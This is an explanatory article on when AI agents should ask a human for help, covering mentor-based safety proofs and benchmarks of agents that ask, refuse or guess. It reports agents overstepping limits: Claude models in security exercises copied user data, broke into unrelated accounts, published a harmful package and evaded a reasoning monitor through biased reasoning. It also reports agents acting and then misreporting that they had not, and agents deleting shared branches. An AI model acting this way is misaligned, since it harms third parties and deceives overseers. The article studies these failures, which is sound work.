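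The proof constructs an environment in which the right action follows no pattern. Each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, such as the weight of a box, and the agent has two possible actions. The proof divides this range into *k* equal regions. A separate coin flip decides which action is right in each region, so an answer about one region gives no information about any other. The right action always has a payoff of 1. The wrong action has a payoff of 1 at the edges of a region, falling to 1 − *L*/(2*k*) in the middle. Because both actions are perfectly safe at the edges, the right action can change from one region to the next without breaking local generalization.

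Suppose there are 1,000,000 steps and 10,000 regions, *L* is 1, and the agent asks 100 questions. At least 9,900 regions never get a question, and in those the agent can only guess. It guesses wrong about 500,000 times. A wrong guess costs 1/20,000 at most and 1/40,000 on average, so the agent's chance of survival is about

(1 − 1/40,000)^500,000 ≈ *e*^−12.5

or roughly four in a million.

The proof needs an intermediate number of regions. With 100 regions, the agent could ask once in each and then always act correctly. With a million, a wrong guess would lower the chance of survival by only 1/4,000,000 on average, and the agent would survive with a probability of about 88%. The proof therefore uses √(100 × 1,000,000) = 10,000 regions, the square root of the product of the number of questions and the number of steps. With *g* questions and *T* steps, the chance of survival is then about *e*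 to the power −(*L*/8)√(*T*/*g*). This approaches zero as *T* grows if *g* grows more slowly than *T*.

In their 2025 conference slides, Plaut and colleagues instead measure regret as the difference between the logarithms of the two chances. Regret in this example would then be 12.5 rather than almost 1.

### When the mentor's policy is learnable

Real mentors are usually more predictable than a series of coin flips, so Plaut and colleagues also assume that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn.

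One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of situations for which the class has a policy matching every possible pattern of right answers. Suppose the mentor lifts boxes by hand up to some weight limit and uses a trolley above it, and the agent doesn't know the limit. The class then has one policy for each possible limit. Its VC dimension is 1, because no limit would put the lighter of two boxes on the trolley and leave the heavier one to be lifted by hand. In the impossibility proof, every pattern across the 10,000 regions is possible, so the VC dimension is 10,000, and it grows with *T*.

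The proof for a finite VC dimension also assumes that the situations are partly random, with no narrow range of situations too likely. Otherwise an opponent could keep choosing boxes whose weights fall between the heaviest one the agent knows to lift by hand and the lightest one it knows to put on the trolley. If the opponent may choose freely, the proof instead assumes a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an opponent can force even the best learner to make, and it is infinite for the class with an unknown weight limit. Plaut and colleagues show that an agent can still succeed against such an opponent for at least some classes with a finite VC dimension and an infinite Littlestone dimension, but they leave open whether a finite VC dimension is always enough.

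The 2024 algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent replaces the class of policies with a finite list that approximates it and gives every policy on the list equal weight.
2. At each step, it asks the mentor with a fixed probability *p*. After each of these random questions, it reduces the weight of every policy that would have acted differently from the mentor.
3. If it doesn't ask, it picks a policy at random, favouring those with more weight, and considers the action that this policy proposes.
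4. It looks for the most similar recorded situation in which the mentor took that same action. If that situation is further away than a threshold, the agent asks the mentor and records the answer. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The first three steps are a version of Hedge, a standard learning algorithm, and they keep the number of mistakes low. Hedge alone could still make a single fatal mistake, so step 4 adds the distance check. Under local generalization, this check limits the added risk from each mistake to *L* times the threshold. Hedge is still needed because the check alone would allow too many small mistakes. With *L* = 1 and a threshold of 0.0001, a million mistakes, each with an added risk of up to 0.0001, could reduce the chance of survival to about *e*^−100.

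The agent can run this algorithm without knowing *L* or the payoffs, so the guarantee holds simultaneously for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. This matters when the agent also has a task to do.

### How many questions this takes

Apart from constants, logarithms and a factor for the complexity of the policy class, the 2024 bounds are

questions ≤ *T*^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)) and regret ≤ *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1))

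where *n* is the number of dimensions, meaning how many numbers describe a situation. Here is what they amount to for a million steps with *L* = 1:

| | One dimension | Ten dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 100,000 | 720,000 |
| Distance beyond which the agent asks | 0.0001 | 0.27 |
| Mistakes | 100 | 2 |
| Largest cost of one mistake | 0.0001 | 0.27 |
| Bound on regret | 0.01 | 0.52 |

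Random questions make up the largest part of the total, and the agent also asks about unfamiliar situations. In ten dimensions, it therefore asks for help on most steps, and the guarantee still allows its chance of survival to be 52 percentage points below the mentor's. The share of steps with a question approaches zero, but in ten dimensions it takes about 10⁴² steps to fall to 10%, compared with a million in one dimension.

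The number of dimensions matters because the agent needs recorded examples close to any situation it might meet. If the examples are spaced a tenth of the way apart along each dimension, it needs about ten examples for one dimension and ten billion for ten dimensions. Most robots would need far more than ten numbers to describe what they see.

The bound on total regret shrinks as *T* grows because the agent knows *T* in advance and adjusts its settings to it. An agent that will run for longer uses a smaller threshold, so each mistake adds less regret. Running for longer does not itself reduce the risk of catastrophe. In one dimension, the bound is 0.1 for a thousand steps and 0.001 for a billion.

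These guarantees only compare the agent with the mentor. If the mentor is likely to cause a catastrophe within *T* steps, the agent can match the mentor and still be dangerous.

Some assumption like local generalization is unavoidable. If every departure from the mentor's action were certain to cause a catastrophe, the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that it can't do this with few questions, even with a finite VC dimension and partly random situations.

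Whether local generalization holds depends on how the agent describes its situation. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, describing a spot by its size alone could violate local generalization, and a better description would put the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't have to construct this description itself, but it must be able to measure distances in it without error. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

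### Avoiding catastrophe while doing a task

An agent that only has to avoid catastrophe may never get anything done. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues, published in a journal in 2026, extends the guarantee to MDPs in which the agent must also earn reward. These MDPs may have infinitely many states, some actions are irreversible, and nobody returns the agent to its starting point.

Regret is now the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when both start in the same state and each follows its own path. In the Heaven or Hell example, an agent that ends up in Hell when its mentor would have gone to Heaven has a regret of *T* − 1. Local generalization now requires that copying the mentor's action from a nearby state lead to nearly the same probabilities for the next state.

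The proof consists of three reductions, each showing how to turn a solution to one problem into a solution to another. An example with a million steps in one dimension and *L* = 1 shows how they fit together. It starts with an algorithm that makes only one mistake if it sees the mentor's action after every step.

**From constant feedback to occasional questions.** The agent runs this algorithm but asks the mentor at only about 32,000 randomly chosen steps, and learns only from the answers. This multiplies the bound on mistakes by at most the number of steps divided by the number of questions, so the agent makes at most about 32 mistakes on average.

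**Limiting the loss from mistakes.** The agent adds the distance check, now with a threshold of 0.001. The 32 mistakes then cause a total loss of at most about 0.03. This total is the sum of the agent's losses rather than a difference between products, and Plaut and colleagues interpret it as the total amount of irreversible damage.

**From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward.** The algorithm stays the same, and the reduction proves that its regret in the MDP is at most *T* + 1 times the previous bound. The new bound here is about 32,000 points out of a possible million.

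The last reduction works because the second bound holds for every suitable payoff function. Plaut and colleagues choose payoff functions that reflect the probabilities of moving between states. If the agent's loss is small on all of these, it visits much the same states as the mentor would. They then divide the regret into two parts. The first comes from being in worse states than the mentor, and is at most *T* times the bound, because a single mistake can reduce the reward at every later step. The second comes from choosing worse actions in the states the agent reaches, and is at most the bound itself.

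The reduction applies to algorithms that are guaranteed to stay close to the mentor in every environment that meets the assumptions. An agent can avoid catastrophe in one house without earning a high reward there. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that never moves avoids the stairs but cleans nothing. The reduction does not cover this case, because an algorithm that always stands still is not guaranteed to stay close to the mentor in all of those environments.

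Both regret and the number of questions now grow as *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)), again leaving out constants, logarithms and complexity. For a million steps, that is about 32,000 questions in one dimension and 530,000 in ten. The agent asks fewer questions than in the 2024 paper, but the bound on avoiding catastrophe is weaker, at 0.03 instead of 0.01 in one dimension. In ten dimensions, the agent could still lose about half the available reward, and it would need about 10²² steps before the share of steps with a question fell to 10%.

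Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Building the finite list of policies takes a lot of computation, and the agent must observe everything relevant about its state. They suggest giving the agent a set of the mentor's past decisions at the start, so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space with its own questions. An agent could also learn from bad but survivable experiences, as people do when they become more careful about food after food poisoning, but their model doesn't include this.

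*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor to ask but can abstain from acting. The agent starts with a policy that works well in familiar situations and unpredictably elsewhere, and it learns only where it can guarantee that an error would not be catastrophic. If its situations come independently from a fixed distribution, its average regret approaches zero, though the bound depends on how often it meets very unfamiliar situations. This approach suits agents that can safely do nothing, so it would not suit a car on a winding road.

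### A finite list of possible worlds

An agent can also start with a list of possible worlds and update their probabilities with Bayes' rule, instead of measuring distances. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves a regret bound for such an agent. The agent starts with *N* hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the mentor behaves. The proof assumes that one of these hypotheses is true and that the numbers of states and actions are finite.

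Kosoy calls a state a trap if entering it makes a large long-term loss unavoidable. The mentor has to meet two conditions. It must never take an action that leads into a trap, and in every state it must have more than some small probability *ε* of taking an action that is best in the long run. The agent can then treat anything the mentor might do as safe. The algorithm works like this:

1. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps.
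2. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the agent takes it. If not, it lets the mentor act.
3. It updates the probabilities using the mentor's action and the next state, and discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold *η*.

This agent can solve the Heaven or Hell problem with one question. Suppose the first action leads to Heaven under one hypothesis, and the second action does under the other. The agent picks the first hypothesis and considers the first action. Under the second hypothesis, the mentor would never take that action, so the agent asks the mentor. When the mentor takes the first action, the agent rules out the second hypothesis.

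The same reasoning limits the number of questions in general. The agent asks only when it is unsure what the mentor might do, so each answer is likely to be informative. Its uncertainty starts at ln *N*, and each question reduces it by an average on the order of *ηε*, so the agent asks on the order of ln *N*/(*ηε*) questions.

The threshold *η* also limits the risk that the agent discards the true hypothesis, which is at most *η*(*N* − 1). With 10 hypotheses, *ε* = 0.1 and *η* = 0.01, the risk is at most 9%, and the formula gives about 2,300 questions. Reducing *η* to 0.001 lowers the limit on the risk to 0.9% but raises the number of questions to about 23,000.

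Kosoy measures time by the discount factor *γ*, so 1/(1 − *γ*) is roughly how many steps ahead the agent cares about. With the best settings, regret grows as the three-quarter power of this number and questions grow as its fourth root. For a million steps, that is about 32,000 points of regret and 32 questions. But these figures leave out a factor that grows roughly as *N*^1.5, where *N* is the number of hypotheses. With 10 hypotheses, this factor is about 32, which raises the regret bound to a million points, the most the agent could lose. The bound is useful only over much longer periods or with fewer hypotheses.

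Kosoy's guarantee is stronger than Plaut and colleagues' in one respect, because it compares the agent with the best possible policy instead of with the mentor. A mentor who chose randomly among the safe actions could be good enough, because the agent would learn from the mentor which actions are safe and work out for itself which are best.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows a much larger set of possible worlds. The set may be infinite, as long as its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. One natural choice is essentially every world that a computer program could simulate. What happens next in a world may depend on its whole history, so the world doesn't have to be an MDP.

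Their agent ranks the possible worlds by probability and keeps the most likely ones until their total probability exceeds *β*. It then chooses the policy that does best in the worst of the worlds it has kept. A higher *β* makes it more pessimistic. Suppose the carpet robot considers three worlds (the values, on a scale from 0 to 1, are invented):

| World | Probability | Value of crossing | Value of the detour |
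|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt is harmless | 60% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Dirt is harmless and the carpet is old | 30% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Dirt is a disaster | 10% | 0 | 0.5 |

With *β* = 0.8, the robot keeps only the first two worlds and crosses the carpet. With *β* = 0.95, it keeps all three and takes the detour, because crossing is worth 0 in the worst of them.

Such an agent would never try anything new by itself, so it sometimes asks the mentor to act. At each step, it draws a world and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates how well this mentor would do in this world. If this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value plus a random positive number, the agent asks. In the example, suppose that *β* is 0.95 and the agent draws a world where dirt is harmless and a mentor who crosses. The mentor's value is 0.9 and the agent's worst-case value is 0.5. If the random number is equally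 likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent asks with a probability of 0.4/2 = 20%. It also asks whenever its own worst-case value is 0.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that the agent asks for help approaches zero and that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor. It can also do better. In one of their examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between "heads", worth 1, and "tails", worth 1/2. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time.

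The main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Let *E* be any event that some program of limited complexity could recognise from the record of the agent's actions and observations. Nobody has to write this program or even know that *E* is bad. The agent's set of worlds includes a copy of the true world that is identical until *E* happens, after which all rewards are zero forever. Until *E* happens, no evidence can distinguish this copy from the true world, so if *β* is high enough, the agent keeps the copy among its plausible worlds. Causing *E* therefore has a worst-case value of zero. The agent chooses something else, or lets the mentor act if every action has a worst-case value of zero.

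If *w* is the probability that the agent gives this copy at the start, the chance that the agent is ever the first to cause *E* is at most

(1 − *β*)/*w*

If *w* is one in a million, the agent must set *β* to at least 0.99999999 to keep the chance below 1%. It would then have to plan for the worst of a very large set of worlds. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor act for a while at the start can make the true world much more probable, which would allow a lower *β*.

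This agent comes closer than most to handling unknown unknowns, because its designers don't need to list what could go wrong. But it must be able to observe some sign of the event. If a rug leaves no trace in the box-pushing robot's observations, no program can recognise from the record that the robot is about to dirty one. The agent is also just as reluctant to be the first to cause a welcome event. And once the mentor has dirtied a rug, the agent can no longer rely on a lack of precedent as a reason to avoid doing so, although dirtying a second rug would count as a new event.

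There are no useful bounds on how long any of this takes. Nobody can run the agent with a rich set of worlds either, because the paper's approximate algorithm goes through every possible future up to a certain length. With 2 actions, 10 observations and 2 rewards, each step has 40 possibilities, so the agent would have to evaluate about 10¹⁶ possible futures over ten steps in each plausible world.

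### Distances or possible worlds

| | Plaut and colleagues | Kosoy | Cohen and Hutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent starts with | A learnable class of policies and a measure of distance | A finite list of hypotheses | A possibly infinite set of worlds and mentors |
| What must be true | The mentor's policy is in the class, and similar states call for similar actions | One hypothesis is correct | The true world and the mentor's policy are in the sets |
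| What the mentor must do | Follow a fixed policy | Avoid traps and sometimes take the best action | Follow any policy in the set |
| Guarantee on reward | Close to the mentor's, with a bound for every *T* | Close to the best possible, with a bound for long periods | At least the mentor's in the end, with no time limit |
| Share of steps with a question | Approaches zero, very slowly in many dimensions | Approaches zero quickly, if the list is short | Approaches zero at an unknown speed |
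| Computation | Expensive | Manageable for short lists and few states | Infeasible except for very simple sets of worlds |

Cohen and Hutter's long-run reward guarantee does not by itself protect against permanent mistakes because, as Plaut and colleagues point out, it compares the agent with the mentor starting from whatever situation the agent has reached. That protection has to come from the separate result about new events.

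An agent that keeps a list of possible worlds can learn more from each question. If one hypothesis is that the owner minds dirt on rugs, a single answer can tell the agent how to treat every rug in the house. With the distance check, a robot has to ask again in each room that looks different enough, even if it has already learned the rule. But if none of the listed worlds is close to the truth, Bayes' rule can make the agent confident in a wrong one. A distance check can still alert the agent to an unfamiliar room, as long as the agent records the features that make it different.

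Plaut and colleagues avoided Bayesian methods because the calculations are hard in complex environments, but they think abandoning these methods would be premature.

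## How language-model agents handle incomplete instructions

Language-model agents usually run without a distance check or a list of possible worlds. Whether they stop to ask depends on their training and instructions. Researchers measure this by giving agents tasks with something missing or wrong and counting how often they ask, refuse or guess.

### When an agent should hold back

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated settings with working tools. The tasks in each pair differ by one change. In one version, the agent has everything it needs and should act. In the other, something makes it wrong to go ahead, and the agent passes only if it refuses or asks for clarification. A model scores on a pair only if it gets both versions right, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores 0, and one that chooses at random scores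 at most 25%.

In the two-houses argument, the robot had the same information in both houses. But here the agent can find the difference in the request, its list of tools or the results of using them, so a careful enough agent could pass every pair. The last column of the table shows the average over the 17 models.

| Reason to hold back | When the agent can find out | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|
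| The request lacks a necessary detail | Before acting | 51% |
| The request could mean several actions | Before acting | 39% |
| The instructions conflict | Before acting | 33% |
| A mistake would be very costly | Before acting | 36% |
| No available tool can do the job | Before acting | 67% |
| A tool fails | While working | 56% |
| Sources contradict each other | While working | 28% |
| A danger comes to light | While working | 55% |

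Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score, 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. GPT-5.5 scored 52.5%, and 13 of the 17 models scored below 50%. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks where they should have acted and held back in 59.1% of the tasks where they shouldn't have. Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back than at acting. Newer models have since replaced the leading ones, so these scores describe the first half of 2026.

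Some failures do much more harm than others. In 59.9% of the runs where the agents should have held back, they did so and told the user. In 17.8% they took no critical action but never made clear that they were holding back, which is unhelpful but mostly harmless. In 19.7% they went ahead, and in the remaining 2.6% they acted and then told the user that they had not or could not. In one task, the agent was told to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, which left the simulated traveller without a flight.

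The agents were also about as likely to refuse or ask when a task would change something (63% of runs) as when it only called for a report (62%). By the value-of-information argument, an agent should be more willing to stop when a mistake would be hard to undo.

AgentAbstain scores refusing and asking a question the same, and nobody answers the agent's questions. It therefore measures whether an agent stops, but not whether it could have obtained the information it needed and finished the task.

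### Invented details

If a user leaves out a setting that a tool needs, the agent can make up a value. In *Learning to Ask*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) had ten volunteers write 1,000 requests for 100 real tools and sorted the faulty ones. Of these, 56% lacked essential information, such as "Set an alarm to wake me up", which gives no time. Others contained errors (17.3%), asked for something the tools could not do (15.3%) or could refer to several things (11.3%).

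Wang and colleagues built a test called Noisy-ToolBench. When a request lacked essential information, GPT-4o asked the expected question 52% of the time. Two early reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, asked it 10% and 0% of the time. The researchers then told the models to check whether the request was complete before each tool call. The rates rose to 90% for GPT-4o, 80% for DeepSeek-R1 and 78% for o3-mini. The models evidently could ask good questions but often did not do so until told to check. The share of tasks with correct tool calls also rose, from 48% to 58% for GPT-4o and from 16% to 54% for o3-mini.

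*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) gives agents requests they cannot fulfil, such as asking for the time in a particular village when they have no tools, or only an irrelevant one. It concludes that training models to reason better makes them invent tools more often. More recent models seem to have improved. In AgentAbstain, a missing tool was the easiest problem to handle. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always abstained when the tool was missing from tasks they had been able to do with it. Missing details in the request were much harder to handle, and the best model passed only 69.4% of those task pairs.

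In a conversation, an agent must also decide when to stop asking questions. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, December 2025) tested ten models on 6,120 short dialogues with simulated users, some of whom gave vague, contradictory or irrelevant replies. At each turn, the model had to choose between asking and answering. GPT-4.1's accuracy in making this choice fell from 77.7% on the first turn to 55.9% on the third, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 75.1% to 66.5%. Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too early.

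The results also include many unnecessary questions. When a user refused to give more information, the right choice was to answer, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in only 14.5% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 40.7%. Even when users had given a precise reply, Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly only 36.8% of the time. These models often failed to judge whether the last reply had settled the matter, so asking too little was not their only problem.

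### Coding tasks with missing requirements

In programming work, an agent may discover a gap only after it has started. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 tasks from existing tests and removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each. In half the tasks the agent had to repair or add to software, and in the other half it had to answer questions by querying a database. One database task was to count "quick pit stops", with "quick" left undefined. The agent could question a simulated colleague, who supplied a missing fact only when asked about it.

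The table gives the share of tasks that each model completed in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database, all facts given | Database, agent must ask | Software, all facts given | Software, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

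The drop is large partly because an agent has to find every gap to complete a task. Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. An agent with an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps would find all four only 14% of the time. The scores therefore understate how often the agents asked about gaps, although GPT-5.3-Codex did miss 86% of the gaps in the database tasks.

Asking everything at the start would not have worked either. With only the written request and no access to the database, Opus 4.6 found 11% of the gaps. An agent may therefore need to explore before it can ask a good question, and to avoid side effects it has to explore without changing anything important.

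*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., October 2026) tested newer models on 100 tasks based on real freelance programming jobs, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agents were told to question a simulated client before writing code. They could ask as many questions as they liked but could not go back to the client later. GPT-6 Astra delivered software that passed every test on 67% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 on 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 on 60%.

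Two cheaper models also did the tasks with no client and with the full requirements:

| Model | No client | Could question the client | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Most of the successes on these projects depended on the agents asking questions, but the agents still did considerably worse than when they had the full requirements from the start. Part of the loss came after they had asked. When the researchers quizzed them, the agents gave wrong answers about 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained, depending on the model. SWE-Clar doesn't show whether these newer models would have asked without being told to. Even with an instruction to ask, the office agents in *Task Success Is Not Enough* often acted without asking.

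### Failing to notice, or noticing and going on

An agent that guesses may not have noticed that anything was missing, or it may have noticed the gap and carried on. In the first case, the agent needs to get better at finding gaps, and in the second, it needs a stronger reason to stop.

Missing information is often harder to recognise than ambiguity. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) explains that the wording of an ambiguous request contains the competing readings, whereas it gives no sign that a fact is missing. For example, "Forward Alice's email" becomes visibly ambiguous once the agent finds two emails, but "push the box across the room" does not mention the rug.

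Researchers can separate the two explanations by asking a model whether a request is ambiguous, then comparing its judgement with how it responds when simply given the request. Su and Cardie (2026) did this in *Knowing but Not Showing*, using ten older models and 1,000 factual questions, such as "Who played Annie?", which has several answers because there are several films. Most of the models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when told to judge them, but when told to answer them, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5%. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made their answers more accurate but made them ask for clarification even less often.

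This is good evidence that models can recognise an ambiguity and still not act on it, but the gap is probably smaller than these figures imply. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so some of their correct verdicts came from a general tendency to say "ambiguous". The other prompt told them to answer, which discouraged them from asking questions. A model can also recognise that something is unclear without knowing what to ask. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026), a test on programming requirements, Claude 3.5 detected 73.2% of ambiguities in sentence structure but rarely identified the ambiguous part (7.9%) or dealt with it (17.1%).

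Logs of agents' work show both kinds of failure. Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failures in HiL-Bench. The GPT models mostly reasoned from false beliefs and gave little sign of having detected a gap. Opus 4.6 often detected one. In 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

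In AgentAbstain, when the reason to stop emerged during the work, 74% of the agents that failed to stop had already received it in a tool's output. That alone doesn't prove that they recognised it. In one of the clearer cases, GPT-5.4 repeated a label marking a document as confidential and under embargo, then produced the protected content.

### Rewards for guessing

Su and Cardie suspect that models proceed with incomplete instructions, instead of asking, because of how developers train them. If people rate a confident answer above a question, the model learns to answer rather than ask. Trinh and colleagues make a similar criticism of standard tests, which give complete instructions and score only the result. An agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement gets the same score as one that checked.

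Suppose the office agent with two "Q3 Plan" emails earns 1 point for forwarding the right one and 0 for anything else. If the grader never answers questions, guessing earns half a point on average and stopping to ask earns nothing, so an agent trained this way should always guess. If the grader does answer and deducts 0.1 points per question, asking earns 0.9. The grader would also have to deduct points for sending the wrong email to a stranger. Otherwise, the agent would learn to guess whenever it was more than 90% sure, however sensitive the email was.

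Showing that such rewards caused a particular model's behaviour is harder, because developers rarely publish enough about their training. AgentAbstain offers some indirect evidence. Within each model, success at acting on a task was almost unrelated to success at holding back on its twin, with a slight negative correlation. Newer Claude and Gemini models had improved mainly at holding back, by 13 and 22 percentage points, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models had become better at acting and worse at holding back. General progress in ability therefore doesn't determine how well a model holds back, and developers' training choices probably have an influence.

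### Training agents to ask

Rewarding good questions should teach a model to ask them, since rewarding guesses can teach it to guess. Trinh and colleagues tried this with Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more common. The model gained 0.3 points for each question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each task, it also received a reward equal to the share of the gaps it had found.

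These numbers determine how sure the model should be before it asks. In a task with four gaps, a useful question earns 0.3 points immediately and another 0.25 at the end. If the question has a probability *p* of being useful, asking pays when

0.55*p* > 0.1(1 − *p*)

which is true when *p* is above about 15%. The reward thus favours asking even when the model is far from certain that it has found a gap. It takes no account of the stakes, so a question about which records to delete earns as much as one about the wording of an error message.

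After training on 120 tasks, the model asked about more of the gaps, wasted fewer questions and completed more of the 30 tasks held back for testing. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. This suggests that the model had learned something more general than a list of details that database users tend to forget. But both kinds of task had the same three types of gap (missing, ambiguous and contradictory information). Every task also had at least one gap, so the model had no chance to learn to recognize a complete request.

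Models also have to learn how many questions to ask. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (November 2026) compares training methods on dialogues in which it is unclear what a phrase refers to. A model trained on examples of correct behaviour asked the right number of questions in 89.1% of the dialogues that needed two and 66.7% of those that needed three. A model trained with ArCHer, a reinforcement-learning method, did so in 64.7% and 34.2%. In one training run with GRPO, another reinforcement-learning method, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 dialogues. By the end of that run, it answered after a single question in 84% of the dialogues that needed two or three. A model trained with another method asked questions but was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 79.2% for a model that never asked.

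Designers can also leave the model unchanged and add a procedure for deciding whether to ask or answer. Luo and colleagues have the agent work in separate steps, listing what is missing or contradictory and estimating what sort of user it is dealing with before it makes that choice. On the second turn of their dialogues, this raised a small Llama model's share of correct choices from 71.2% to 88.4%.

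### Agents that misjudged where they were

In the tests described so far, the agent lacked a fact about the task. In 2026, several Claude models did real damage because they misunderstood their whole situation. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published an assessment of these incidents in September 2026. All of them happened during security exercises in which the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. The instructions did not say which systems were part of the exercise, and they said the model had no internet access when a configuration error had given it access.

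Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and went on to copy user data and delete records. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Like the carpet robot, the model lacked a fact it could have learned by asking one question, and that fact would probably have changed what it did.

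An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real. It concluded that it was in a complete replica, although most of its evidence suggested otherwise, and it broke into accounts unrelated to the exercise. It stopped as soon as it realised its mistake, but that may have been luck, since it continued in most of Anthropic's reruns.

The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a harmful package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly stated that all this was a simulation. Anthropic's first account of the three cases, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), largely accepted such statements and described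 the incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September, for two main reasons.

- **Changed evidence.** Anthropic reran the model from points in the middle of the episode and made it clearer that the surroundings were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.
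- **Evidence out of context.** Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same tool outputs one at a time, without the task. These copies were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system.

So the model could interpret the evidence when it had no task to finish. During the task, it read the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning. Anthropic names recklessness as the other fault. In some of its reasoning, the model treated whether the system was real as irrelevant because the next step would work either way. An agent like this is unlikely to ask for help, even when it has excellent information, because it doesn't think its decision depends on the missing fact. A monitoring program that read the model's reasoning would have missed the incident too, because it accepted the model's argument that nothing was real.

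In a fourth incident, which Anthropic has examined less closely, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, had no way to do so, and then broke into outside systems. Recognising a problem is of limited use to an agent that cannot stop its task or contact anyone.

In the exercises, the models were told to attack something and ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models always stated first that their surroundings were simulated. This time they were right, so it is hard to tell what they would have done on the real internet.

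### What developers ask of their agents

Developers' guidelines already call for most of the behaviour that these tests check for. In the late 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI wants an agent to work within a scope agreed with the user. This scope covers acceptable side effects and when the agent must pause for clarification or approval. If the agent could do better by going outside the scope, it should ask first. It should also prefer actions that are easy to reverse.

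Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, gives more weight to the drawbacks of waiting. On long tasks, Anthropic wants Claude to look for ways to ask a question without halting, or to make its choices clear and reversible, and to keep working in the meantime. It wants Claude to be especially cautious before a potentially destructive action, because a pause is most likely to be worthwhile then. This is an informal version of the value-of-information argument. Neither document can make a model recognise what it has missed, and AgentAbstain's almost identical refusal rates for reports and for real changes suggest that models do not yet apply the principle reliably.

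Agents do ask questions in everyday use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its models. According to The Decoder, the study found that on complex tasks the programming agent Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. People also watched less closely when the work was harder, so more depended on the agent deciding to stop. Some form of human oversight covered 87% of tool calls on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

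## Asking too little and asking too often

An agent that asks too little does damage that a question would have prevented, or has to redo its work. Asking too often takes up people's time, and after enough questions they may stop reading them carefully. How much an agent should ask therefore depends on how much of people's time and attention a question takes, as well as on what the agent doesn't know.

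### The costs of silence and of questions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples, adapted from the company's internal incident log, of agents acting on unclear requests when one question would have settled what the user meant. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a software project. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague.

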